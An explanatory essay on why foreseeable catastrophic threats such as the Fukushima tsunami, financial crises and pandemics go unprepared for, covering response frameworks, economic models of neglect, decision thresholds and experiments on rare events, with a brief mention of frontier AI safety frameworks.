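# Preparing for Foreseeable but Neglected Catastrophic Threats: Finance, Public Health, Climate and Frontier AI

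## Foreseeable but neglected threats and the parts of a response framework

A foreseeable but neglected threat is a probable, severe danger that the people who could act on it know about but have not adequately prepared for. Financial crises, pandemics and climate change are the usual examples. A response framework is a plan that people make before such a danger arrives. It specifies what they will do, who will do it and what signal will trigger each action.

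During the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, part of the emergency plan was missing. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut the plant's power and disabled its cooling. To prevent an explosion, the staff had to vent a reactor, which means releasing gas from the containment vessel around it before the pressure climbs too high. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Máckowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) reports that the staff found no instructions in the emergency manual for venting without electricity. They improvised, and an explosion followed.

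Official inquiries support the core of this story. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, in the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), found no operating manual for venting in a total loss of power, no staff training for it and no stock of equipment. Its chairman, Yotaro Hatamura, told PBS in *Was Fukushima an Accident Waiting to Happen?* that it was "safest to say that there was no manual". NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission, found that a severe-accident manual did exist, but sections of its diagrams were missing and workers had to use it by flashlight. Neither inquiry established that a better manual would have prevented the explosions. The government's committee thought it too early to judge whether faster depressurisation and water injection would have prevented them, and NAIIC concluded that, given the poor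 training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the blackout had begun.

### Probable, severe, visible and neglected

More than 110,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident, and the danger was foreseeable. According to NAIIC, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all electricity. In 2008 TEPCO recalculated the possible wave height at more than 15 metres, and the tsunami that later struck also exceeded 15 metres. The plant's licences had assumed 3.1 metres, and its working assumption by 2008 was about 6 metres.

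Probability is the hardest test to apply. Máckowiak and Wiederholt call the shock a low-probability event, the government's committee used much the same words, and the nuclear regulator had told operators that they need not consider a station blackout because the probability was small. NAIIC nonetheless judged the direct causes to have been "all foreseeable". Part of the disagreement comes from not specifying a period. A wave that arrives once in a thousand years on average has a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving in any one year, but about a 4 per cent chance over the forty years that a reactor might run. The chance is higher still for a country with many coastal plants. "Probable" therefore has to mean something like "likely enough, over the period for which somebody is responsible, that the expected harm justifies preparing". Fukushima meets that definition. It would not qualify if "probable"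 meant "more likely than not", though banking crises and influenza pandemics would, because they recur.

People can neglect a threat even after taking some steps against it. TEPCO raised its assumed wave height twice, and the Investigation Committee records that it had reasons for setting the 15-metre figure aside. Its engineers had calculated that figure by applying a wave model from a stretch of coast about 200 kilometres to the north, and a separate estimate of over 9 metres rested on researchers' unfinished model of a tsunami in 869. Reasons like these can nearly always be found, and they look worse after a disaster, when everyone knows which of the many warnings was right. It is fairer to judge preparation by what the responsible people knew at the time. The committee thought TEPCO's preparation fell short even by that standard, because written records cover only a few past tsunamis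 and one large wave can disable many safety systems at once.

### Gray rhinos and predictable surprises

Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, uses the term "gray rhino" for a foreseeable but neglected threat, one that is big, dangerous and coming straight at people who can still choose whether to act. She introduced the term at Davos in 2013 and published a book on it in 2016. The colour suits a neglected threat because the names "black rhino" and "white rhino" distract people from the obvious fact that both kinds are gray.

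The idea grew out of two debt crises. Wucker recalled in a 2016 talk that a proposal to write down Argentina's debt by about 30 per cent circulated on Wall Street in 2001. Bankers told her privately that everybody thought it necessary but that they would lose their jobs for saying so in public. Argentina defaulted, and its creditors lost more than 70 per cent. Ten years later traders and bankers discussed Greece's debt openly, and early in 2012 the private creditors agreed to a large restructuring at the last minute. Wucker wanted to know why some people who see a crisis coming act and others do not. Two cases cannot settle that question, especially since Greece's creditors had Argentina's example in front of them and the whole euro at stake, but they explain why she puts so much weight on choice.

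Her answer takes the form of five stages, which she sets out most briefly in an article for the World Economic Forum, *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?*:

1. Denial. People refuse the information. Wucker grants that this has a use, since it lets them absorb a shock gradually.
2. Muddling. They accept that the problem exists and find reasons not to deal with it yet.
3. Diagnosing. They work out the causes and look for the right remedy.
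4. Panic. The crisis is at hand, and the urgency that finally makes people act also warps their judgement.
5. Action, which sometimes comes only after the damage.

The stages are a loose description. Wucker gives no rule for how long each one lasts or what moves a group to the next, and she placed climate change in all five at once because different groups had reached different stages. It is hard to see what case would count against the scheme. It does capture the fact that people are least inclined to act early, when action is cheaper and more likely to succeed.

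About a decade earlier, the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins had arrived at a similar idea. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman repeats their book's definition of a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Typically the problem has been getting worse, some people know about it, and the decision-makers have not made it a priority. One of his main examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Although nobody in the US government knew that terrorists would use four airliners to attack New York and Washington, officials knew that hijackers had tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and that a failed plot discovered in 1995 had involved hijacking eleven American airliners at once. Government auditors had also reported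 on lax screening at US airports. Bazerman attributes such failures to cognitive, organisational and political barriers acting together, and warns against singling out one as the cause.

Watkins and Bazerman's remedy, proposed in the *Harvard Business Review* and summarised by West in *Best In Brief*, has three steps: recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Leaders have to notice the threat, rank it above other claims on their money and attention, and then get people to act against it.

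Many cases fit both ideas, but the two terms refer to different things. A gray rhino is a danger that is in plain view before it strikes. Wucker described gray rhinos to Jaye (2017), in *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, as things that people are talking about but not doing anything about. A predictable surprise is the event that catches an organisation unprepared, and knowledge of it may be scattered across reports that nobody has put together, as it was before September 2001. Recognising it can then take real work, whereas the difficulty with a gray rhino is mostly admitting what everybody can see. Bazerman also requires less certainty about particulars. It is enough to know that a large disaster of some kind is coming, even if nobody can say which, when or how large.

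Wucker's stages describe how far a group has got in responding to a threat, while the three steps of Watkins and Bazerman identify which task it left undone. On Wucker's scale, TEPCO in 2008 was somewhere between denial and muddling. In Watkins and Bazerman's terms, its engineers had recognised the threat but its managers had not made it a priority, which is more useful to anyone who has to repair the organisation.

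### Why a black swan calls for a different kind of plan

A black swan is Nassim Taleb's name for an extreme event that lies outside normal expectations and that people explain only afterwards. The name refers to Europeans who had seen only white swans and could not imagine black ones. With gray rhinos and predictable surprises, somebody knew of the danger beforehand. Wucker contrasts her gray rhino with the black swan and criticizes the popularity of Taleb's image for two reasons. People can identify a black swan only in hindsight, so the concept gives them little help in looking ahead. It also lets officials claim after a disaster that nobody could have seen it coming. Taleb himself has objected to one such use, saying in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic was not a black swan.

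The distinction matters because it determines what planners can prepare. For a known danger, they can write a plan that specifies which valve to open by hand, where the tools are and who goes. For a danger nobody has imagined, they can only hold general reserves, such as cash, spare staff, supplies, and permission for people on the spot to use their judgement. Reserves help in both cases, but they are expensive to keep idle and do not replace specific instructions, such as how to vent a reactor in the dark.

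The line between black swans and gray rhinos is not sharp in practice. Wucker told Jaye that behind every supposed black swan there is a group of gray rhinos, and that the 2008 financial crisis came from several well-publicized dangers whose combined effect was very hard to predict. Planners could have prepared for each danger without foreseeing the combination. A specific remedy also does not always require a specific forecast. After the attacks of September 2001, a US security order included a set of measures to protect against terrorism, in a subsection known as B.5.b. NAIIC thought that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the Japanese regulator had passed those measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had put them in place. The measures could have helped against a tsunami because a tsunami, like an attack, can leave a plant without its normal power and cooling.

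### The five parts of a response framework

A response framework has five parts. The trigger is the observable condition that makes an action due, and the action is what people have agreed in advance to do. The owner is the person or body that must do it. Resources are the staff, money and equipment the owner needs, and the review is a regular check on whether the other parts still fit the danger. A small town's flood plan tied to a river gauge has all five parts, and any one of them can fail while the others remain sound.

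| Part | In the town's flood plan | How it can fail by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The gauge at the bridge reads 4 metres | The gauge jams, or at 4 metres the low streets are already under water |
| Pre-planned action | Close the riverside road, put up barriers, move residents of the low streets to the school | The plan asks for "appropriate measures", and the crews have to invent them on the night |
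| Owner | The fire service's duty officer, who needs nobody's permission | The fire service and the council each wait for the other to give the order |
| Resources | Barriers, pumps, fuel and a bus, in a depot on high ground | The council sold the pumps to save money, or the depot floods first |
| Review | A rehearsal every autumn, and a fresh look at the levels after each flood | Builders put houses on the water meadow and nobody redraws the plan |

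Fixing all this early means nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The council can study maps in dry July weather and debate whether the road should close at 4 metres or 4.5, so that the duty officer in November only has to read a gauge. However, a fixed trigger will sometimes close the road for a flood that never comes, and councillors who remember the last false alarm may want to set the level higher than is safe.

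Each of the five parts failed somewhere at Fukushima. The trigger failed at Unit 1, which needed water from another source as soon as its isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system, stopped working. The Investigation Committee found that when the condenser stopped, the operators at first assumed it was running normally, and the emergency centres at the plant and at head office continued to assume so. Nobody recognised that the condition for acting had been met. The pre-planned action was also missing. When staff needed to vent, they looked for a procedure and found none. The lack of a written procedure also slowed the pumping of water from fire engines.

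Inside the plant, ownership was clear. The plant's rules had shift supervisors make the decisions in an accident, according to the Investigation Committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. But a clear owner with no planned action can only improvise, which is why the parts need separate checks. Above the plant level, ownership was unclear. The government never issued the notice that would have delegated authority to the head of the local emergency headquarters, who had to make decisions as if it had. The prime minister's office also bypassed the regional emergency team and contacted the plant directly, which NAIIC judged to have disrupted the planned chain of command.

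The local response lacked adequate resources. Officials were supposed to run it from an "off-site center" about 5 kilometres from the reactors, but the building had no air filters. Staff had to abandon it as radiation rose, with power and telephone lines down and food, water and fuel running short. Japan's internal affairs ministry had pointed out in February 2009 that the building could not keep radiation out, but the nuclear regulator took no concrete steps to fit filters.

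That last detail is also a failure of review, because people had checked the arrangements and found the fault, but no rule obliged anyone to act on the finding. Similarly, the regulator received TEPCO's wave calculations in 2009 and again in March 2011 and asked for no specific measures. One lesson is that a framework should treat a sufficiently bad review finding as a trigger, with an action and an owner attached.

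Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Severe harm from it is discussed in terms of foreseeable threats and response frameworks for two reasons. Developers and governments have named dangers in advance, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Several developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies triggered when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. People disagree about whether such harm is probable, severe and visible. In 2017 Wucker told Jaye that AI was an "unidentified" rhino, a threat whose nature was still unclear, though she was thinking mainly of jobs.

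## Economic models of why visible dangers go unprepared for

TEPCO's managers had a calculation of the tsunami but did not raise the plant's defences to match it. Economists have built models in which people who act reasonably, given what they want and know, also fail to prepare for dangers they can see. Three of these models start from different obstacles: planners have too little attention for every threat, members of a group would rather not believe bad news, and voters cannot tell useful prevention from waste. A rule for acting under uncertainty gives the probability at which preparing becomes worthwhile. Such a standard is needed because leaving a small risk alone is often the right decision.

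### Limited attention

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model a planner who can do only a limited amount of thinking. The planner decides today what to do tomorrow in each of two situations, normal times and a rare event. Tomorrow there will be no time to think, so the planner will carry out the plan. The planner does not know the best action for either situation but can narrow it down by thinking. A poor action causes a loss that grows with the square of its distance from the best one. They measure thought in bits, the unit of information theory, and each bit the planner devotes to a situation cuts the expected loss there to a quarter of its previous level.

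A sensible planner puts each bit where it removes the most expected loss, after weighting that loss by the chance that the situation will arise. If there are enough bits to reach both situations, the planner ends up with equal weighted losses:

probability of the rare event × expected loss in it = probability of normal times × expected loss in them

Suppose that mistakes are equally harmful in both situations, that the planner is equally unsure what to do in each, and that the rare event has a 1 per cent chance. Let the expected loss without planning be 1 in each situation. Weighted by probability, the loss is 0.99 for normal times and 0.01 for the rare event. The planner therefore uses about the first 3.3 bits on normal times, which brings the weighted loss there down to 0.01. With 4 bits, the planner has about 0.7 left and divides it evenly between the two situations. Planning then removes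 about 38 per cent of the expected loss in the rare event and over 99 per cent in normal times. With only 3 bits, the planner uses them all on normal times and does not prepare for the rare event.

The remaining loss is 99 times as large in the rare event as in normal times, the inverse of the event's odds of 1 to 99. If the event had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the ratio would be about a thousand. An organisation's good record in ordinary conditions is therefore poor evidence of how it would do in an emergency. The planner is not making a mistake. In the published version of the model, *Lack of preparation for rare events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) describe people as "consciously unprepared". Nothing in the model so far calls for correction, because a regulator who cared about the same losses and had the same few bits would divide those bits in the same way.

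A planner gives more attention to the rare event when its stakes are higher. If a mistake there does ten times as much damage, a planner with 4 bits removes about 80 per cent of the expected loss. But the loss was ten times larger to begin with, so the remaining loss is more than three times what it was when the stakes were equal, and still 99 times the loss in normal times. The planner would split attention evenly only if the stakes were 99 times higher in the rare event.

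Limited liability discourages preparation by capping what the planner can lose. If a company with 100 million euros of its own causes a billion euros of damage, its owners lose 100 million. They would lose the same amount if a plan halved the damage, so the plan is worth nothing to them. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove that even a cap that is equally generous in normal times and in the rare event shifts the planner's attention further towards normal times, provided that the protection is not too strong and that the planner would otherwise have given the rare event some thought. Planners already do worse in the rare event, so they reach the cap more often there, and thinking about it saves them less. Society still bears the damage beyond the cap, so neglect is no longer efficient, and a regulator would want the planner to give the rare event more attention.

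Copying others has a similar effect. Suppose the best action is halfway between what the situation requires and the average of what others do. If others have not studied the rare event, their actions will not reflect the circumstances when it happens, so a planner who has to stay close to them gains less from understanding those circumstances. In the example with a 1 per cent event and equal stakes, this reduces attention to the event to zero even with 4 bits. Whether society loses from this is less clear than with limited liability, because people who think harder about a situation also become harder for others to predict. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt thought that copying mattered less than limited liability in the crises they examined.

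In this model, skill at routine work carries over only weakly to rare emergencies. If the best actions in the two situations have a correlation of 0.3, knowing exactly what to do in normal times removes just 9 per cent of the expected loss in the rare event, because the benefit depends on the square of the correlation. Letting staff think after the emergency has begun reduces the damage, but it does not change how a planner divides attention beforehand, because it helps by the same proportion in both situations.

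Years without a disaster reduce preparation further. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt consider a planner who starts with the correct belief that an event has a 1 per cent chance each year, holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on a hundred years of records, and then sees a hundred years without the event. Under the ordinary rules of probability, the planner's estimate falls to 0.5 per cent. When the event comes, the estimate doubles back to 1 per cent and the planner gives the risk much more attention. The planner is therefore least prepared just before the disaster, despite having reasoned correctly throughout.

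Models differ on how a disaster affects later preparation. Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, extends the idea over many periods. People in his model ignore sufficiently unlikely events, and when one happens they no longer know what to expect next. They then spread their effort over many possibilities, so they put more effort into preparation in total but are worse prepared for each one. This result depends on the assumption that preparing for a likely event takes no more effort than preparing for an unlikely one. In Máckowiak and Wiederholt's model, by contrast, a disaster leaves people better prepared if the same disaster happens again.

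The table applies their formulas to the cases above and adds a much more probable danger.

| The danger | Loss that planning removes with 3 bits | With 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent chance, equal stakes | none | 38 per cent |
| 1 per cent chance, ten times the stakes | 61 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1 per cent chance, equal stakes, half copying others | none | none |
| 0.5 per cent chance (the estimate after a hundred quiet years), equal stakes | none | 12 per cent |
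| 20 per cent chance, equal stakes | 75 per cent | 88 per cent |

Scarce attention explains why people neglect improbable dangers, but the last row shows the model's main limit. Even a planner with 3 bits gives plenty of attention to a danger with a one-in-five chance, so people's neglect of probable dangers must have another cause.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's example of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst of the financial crisis, is close to this limit. From the price of insurance against Lehman's default, they estimate a one-year default probability of about 0.2 per cent before August 2007 and about 3 per cent on average from then until the bankruptcy. On the weekend before the bankruptcy, officials and bankers met in New York and spent nearly all their time planning a sale of the bank and very little on what to do if the hole in its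 accounts was too big for a sale. At 3 per cent, a planner with 4 bits and equal stakes would remove 64 per cent of the loss, and by that weekend the chance of a large hole must have been well above 3 per cent. Since nobody can measure the officials' bits, one can always suppose they had fewer than 4, which makes the model hard to refute.

The model also covers only the work of thinking through what to do. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt assume that once people know the right action, carrying it out costs almost nothing. That may be true of adding a missing page to a manual, but not of building a sea wall or stockpiling masks, where everybody may know what to do and nobody wants to pay.

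### Collective denial

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models how people respond to bad news they have already received. The members of a group work on a joint project, and all of them see the same signal about whether it is a good one. If the signal is bad, they can accept it, or they can explain it away or forget it, which takes mental effort. Accepting it leads to better decisions, but denying it lets them feel more hope and less dread until the outcome arrives.

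Each member chooses whether to put effort into the project, and the final payoff is

U = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Effort is either 0 or 1. The project's value per unit of effort, θ, is high if the signal was good and low if it was bad. The weight α is how much a person's payoff depends on their own choice, and 1 − α is how much it depends on everyone else's.

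Suppose a project has turned harmful, with θ = −10, and α is a quarter. A member who faces the facts stops contributing. If the others have faced them too, nobody contributes, the payoff is zero and there is no loss to dread. If the others are in denial and carry on, the realist can expect a payoff of −10 × 0.75 = −7.5 and has no way to prevent it. Believing the warning then means dreading a loss that other people will cause. In both cases, a member in denial wastes the same effort on a bad project. But denial spares that member much more dread when the others are also in denial, which is why it spreads.

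The sign of θ decides whether this happens. If the signal was disappointing but the project still does some good, say θ = 2, the others' misplaced optimism brings the realist 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. That makes the bad news easier to accept, so some people's denial makes others less likely to join them. In Bénabou's model, people come to share a delusion because they harm one another by acting on it. The model leaves out the usual reasons for following a crowd. Nobody has private information for others to infer, and nobody gains by matching what others do, as planners do in Máckowiak and Wiederholt's model. When people depend on each other enough, the same group with the same facts can settle into either shared realism or shared denial.

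In a hierarchy, an engineer's prospects depend heavily on whether the division head continues a project, while the head's prospects depend very little on any one engineer. If the head accepts a warning about the project, the project stops and the engineer can accept the warning too. If the head rejects it, the project continues whatever the engineer believes, so accepting the warning brings the engineer only dread. The engineer's beliefs hardly affect the head's temptation to deny the warning. Subordinates in effect take their beliefs from the leader, so a sound warning from below may do little unless leaders have their own reasons to face it.

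People in the model can neglect a danger even when the evidence has made it likely, which the attention model could not explain. However, Bénabou assumes that the project looked worthwhile before the news arrived, so deniers have an earlier, more hopeful view to return to. A project that everybody expected to fail from the start would not have attracted them.

The model also gives a reason to protect dissenters and whistle-blowers before any bad news arrives. Members of a group can see in advance that this protection will make them better off, but once bad news arrives, they may all prefer to silence the person who brings it. For the same reason, a trigger and the action attached to it also have to be settled beforehand.

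Bénabou cites work by Cheng and colleagues on mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before 2008. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who were only cheating their customers would be unlikely to have risked their own money this way. The finding fits the model, in which those with the most at stake deceive themselves most, but it would also fit if optimists about housing were the ones who took jobs in mortgages. Bénabou acknowledged that, when he wrote, nobody had formally studied such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Much of his case rests on inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which leave out organisations that denied a warning and were lucky. The model also does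 not predict which of the two states a group will settle into, and it explains less where the people in charge have little to dread.

### Voters who cannot tell prevention from waste

How much elected officials spend on preparing for a danger often depends less on their own view of it than on how voters will judge the spending. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) ask why democracies struggle to adopt policies with costs now and benefits later, without assuming that voters are short-sighted or foolish. In their model, as Hartmann (2023) describes it in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, voters can see what the government spent on prevention, whether a disaster happened and what relief followed, but they do not know how likely the disaster was beforehand or whether the politician is honest. Corrupt politicians profit from prevention contracts and will spend on prevention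 even when it does not benefit voters.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 politicians in 100 are corrupt and always build a dam, while the other 80 build one only if the town needs it, which happens in one term out of ten. Then 20 corrupt politicians and 8 honest ones build dams. For a voter who sees a new dam and cannot judge the need for it, the probability that its builder is corrupt is 20 in 28, or 71 per cent. None of the 72 politicians who built nothing is corrupt, so the voter does better to vote out the dam-builders and keep the rest. An honest politician who knows that the town needs a dam then has to choose between building it and keeping her seat. If honest politicians respond by building fewer dams, a new dam becomes even stronger evidence of corruption.

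Gailmard and Patty show that this situation can be stable. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. In the example, re-electing an incumbent who has built nothing makes sense because an unknown challenger has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt. Relief raises less suspicion, because the need for it is plain after a flood and the voters who receive food or money can tell whether it came. So voters may reasonably reward relief more than prevention, even though they want more prevention.

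Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans, found strong support for spending on prevention, and concluded that political scientists had been wrong to blame the public. That support does not in itself contradict Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters want more prevention. The model is harder to reconcile with the findings that people reward hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief and that support holds up even among those who distrust the government. Gilens and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for why prevention wins so few votes: relief makes the news and prevention does not, so voters may never hear about it. This problem does not arise in the surveys, because respondents are told what the hypothetical candidate did.

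Other research supports parts of the mechanism. Hartmann ran an experiment in a part of Malawi that floods almost every year, where people can have little doubt that prevention is useful. They still rewarded relief efforts more than preparation, but they valued preparation about as highly as relief once they learned that it had worked. He found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained the difference. However, UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research in which voters were less willing to pay for prevention if policymakers seemed to benefit from it. There seems to be stronger evidence for the general idea that voters withhold support because they cannot judge prevention than for the specific claim that they fear corruption.

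The model applies only to organisations that answer to voters, which excludes most companies. It also assumes that voters cannot check for themselves whether the town needs a dam. If they could, an honest politician could build one without political risk, and the argument would no longer hold. Publishing a credible estimate of the danger before anyone decides on the spending would therefore help more than urging voters to think ahead.

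### When to act on an uncertain warning

Suppose that acting costs C and averts a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Without action the expected loss is p × L. Acting is worthwhile when this is more than C, which means when

p > C/L

If the loss is 50 times the cost of acting, the threshold probability is 2 per cent. Somebody who acts whenever the probability is exactly 2 per cent will face, on average, 49 false alarms for every real danger. The 50 actions together cost as much as the one loss they avert, so up to 49 false alarms for each real danger are worth accepting. If action averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

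This rule sets the probability at which a danger counts as "probable", as long as the probability and the cost cover the same period. A thousand-year wave is too unlikely in any one year to justify spending a fiftieth of the possible loss every year, but its chance of occurring during a reactor's forty years justifies spending that amount once on a wall that lasts. The rule can also set a trigger in the town's flood plan: the road should close when the river is high enough that the chance of a dangerous flood equals the cost of closing the road divided by the harm that closing it would avert.

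Decision-makers often face a different C and L from the public's. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, model a politician who loses her seat in either of two ways: a disaster strikes after she did nothing, or she acts and voters later learn that there was no danger. Voters may never learn this, because a floodgate that holds back all the water also hides how high the flood would have been. Let y be the chance that they do not find out. If she does nothing, she loses her seat with probability p. If she acts, she loses it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − y). She is better off acting when

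p > (1 − y)/(2 − y)

When prevention costs a fiftieth of the loss from a disaster, voters want the policymaker to act once the risk reaches 2 per cent. But a false alarm that comes to light hurts her as much as a disaster does, so if every false alarm comes to light, she waits until the disaster is more likely than not. She becomes willing to act at lower risks as more false alarms stay hidden, and would act on the slightest risk if they all did, but her threshold falls to 2 per cent only if about 98 per cent of them stay hidden.

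Those results apply to voters who judge a policy only by how it turned out. Fishman and Klunover find that voters who try to work out whether the politician is competent do worse. In their model, a competent politician knows the true probability of disaster, and an incompetent one knows only the average. If incompetent politicians always acted and competent ones acted only when the risk was high, voters would see action as a sign of incompetence and vote against politicians who acted, so nobody would act. The same argument applies in reverse if incompetent politicians never act. Every politician therefore does the same thing regardless of the risk, and the competent ones' knowledge goes unused. As in Gailmard and Patty's model, voters do harm by drawing sensible conclusions about a politician from her choices. A trigger for action that the legislature fixed beforehand would reduce the problem,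 since a politician who follows a rule reveals little about herself.

The C/L rule compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the option of acting later. Suppose that acting costs 1 million, the loss would be 50 million, and the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. A survey due in a year will show whether it is. If nothing can happen before then, a planner who waits will spend the million only if the survey confirms the danger, at an average cost of 100,000. Waiting is the better choice, even though 10 per cent is far above the rule's 2 per cent threshold for acting.

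The answer changes if the disaster may arrive first. Let h be the chance that a real danger strikes during the year of waiting. The expected cost of waiting, in millions, is then

0.1 × [50h + (1 − h)]

This is more than the 1 million cost of acting at once if h is above about 18 per cent. The threshold is lower when the initial suspicion is stronger. If the danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, waiting is worse once h exceeds 2 per cent.

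Irreversible loss weakens the case for waiting because it removes the chance to correct the mistake. If the town in the 10 per cent example could fully repair any damage from the year of waiting for 5 million, waiting would cost at most half a million on average, even if a real danger were sure to strike within that year. Waiting would then always be better than spending 1 million at the start. Delay is dangerous in the original example because nobody can recover the 50 million loss. Irreversible spending, by contrast, strengthens the case for waiting. A town cannot get its money back from a concrete wall that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can drop an annual drill after a year. A planner who is unsure can therefore take the cheap, reversible steps at once and leave the expensive, permanent ones until more is known.

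The rule requires an estimate of the probability, which for new dangers may be little better than a guess. It also gives poor guidance at the extremes. If L is the death of everybody, C/L is so close to zero that almost any disaster scenario passes the test. An organisation that faces fifty dangers that each pass the test may not have the money or attention to prepare for all of them, which is the same problem the planner with 4 bits has.

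Information may not arrive on time, so a planner who has good reason to wait can write down what she is waiting for, when it is due and what she will do if it has not come by then. Without that record, nobody can distinguish her waiting from muddling, the second of Wucker's stages.

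## Experiments and voting records on neglect and on planning ahead

The people in these models draw sensible conclusions from what they know. Experiments can show how people learn about a danger, which most do by living through long periods in which nothing happens.

### Learning the odds from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked. Every press showed one outcome, drawn at the gamble's true odds. They then chose which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of the six problems, so each percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

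| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
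| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice in the third row most closely resembles preparing for a disaster. The sure loss of 3 is like an insurance premium against a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, and is slightly less than the average loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds chose the sure loss, while most of those who learned by pressing buttons did not. In all six problems, the students who pressed buttons chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The average gap between the two groups was 36 percentage points, though the gap in the second row could be due to chance.

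Much of this happened because people stopped looking early. The typical student pressed about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and in seven draws a 10 per cent event fails to appear almost half the time. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also relied more on their most recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half, and people have seldom seen a rare event recently.

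Hertwig and his colleagues concluded that decisions from experience need a separate theory. Fox and Hadar (2006) disagreed in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. They compared each choice in the raw data with the outcomes the person had seen, instead of with the odds, which only the experimenters knew. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely followed what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Many people had therefore neglected a danger because they had seen it too rarely or never, rather than because they dismissed what they had seen.

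Better records would do little good if people discounted rare events that they knew about, but they can help if people neglect such events because they have seen too few cases. A manager who holds a post for twenty years has an 82 per cent chance of never experiencing a once-a-century event, but fifty comparable plants would together experience about ten such events in that time. Pooling the plants' records would give the manager roughly the same kind of information that the students got from reading the odds.

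Records may not be enough, though, because people seem to rely more on experience when they have both. Offered a sure loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people who have read the odds tend at first to take the sure loss, but they switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. TEPCO's managers were in something like this position in 2008, with a calculation on paper and decades in which no such wave had come. The comparison is loose because the students in these experiments were playing for cents, and "rare" meant anything up to 20 per cent, far more common than a great tsunami.

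### Near misses

People can treat a near miss as a success instead of learning from it as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including students and NASA staff, to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a problem that did no harm because of luck. People rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, and well above the one whose mission had failed.

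In another task, players steering a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm threatened. Players who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms undamaged drove on more often than those who did not, although both groups had read the same odds of damage.

It is reasonable to relax somewhat after a lucky escape when nobody knows the odds, just as the planner in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model reasonably lowered its estimate after a hundred quiet years. This reasoning doesn't justify Dillon and Tinsley's players relaxing, because they had been given the odds.

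In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss can also make people more careful if the account of it stresses how close the harm came. The wording of an incident report may matter as much as whether anybody files one. For example, a report on the same incident could say "the backup system worked" or "only one system prevented an explosion." However, all these tasks were short and hypothetical, and participants didn't have to face the consequences of what happened to the rover or defend a delay to a superior.

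### Hindsight and what an inquiry can prove

Much of the evidence that disasters were foreseeable comes from inquiries held afterwards, when knowing the outcome can make it seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). Participants read an account of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four endings had been. Some were given no ending, while the others were given one of the four as the true ending, which varied by group. People tended to rate the ending they had been given as more likely than did those given none, and it also affected which facts in the account they considered important. In a further experiment, people still rated the ending they had been given as too likely when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

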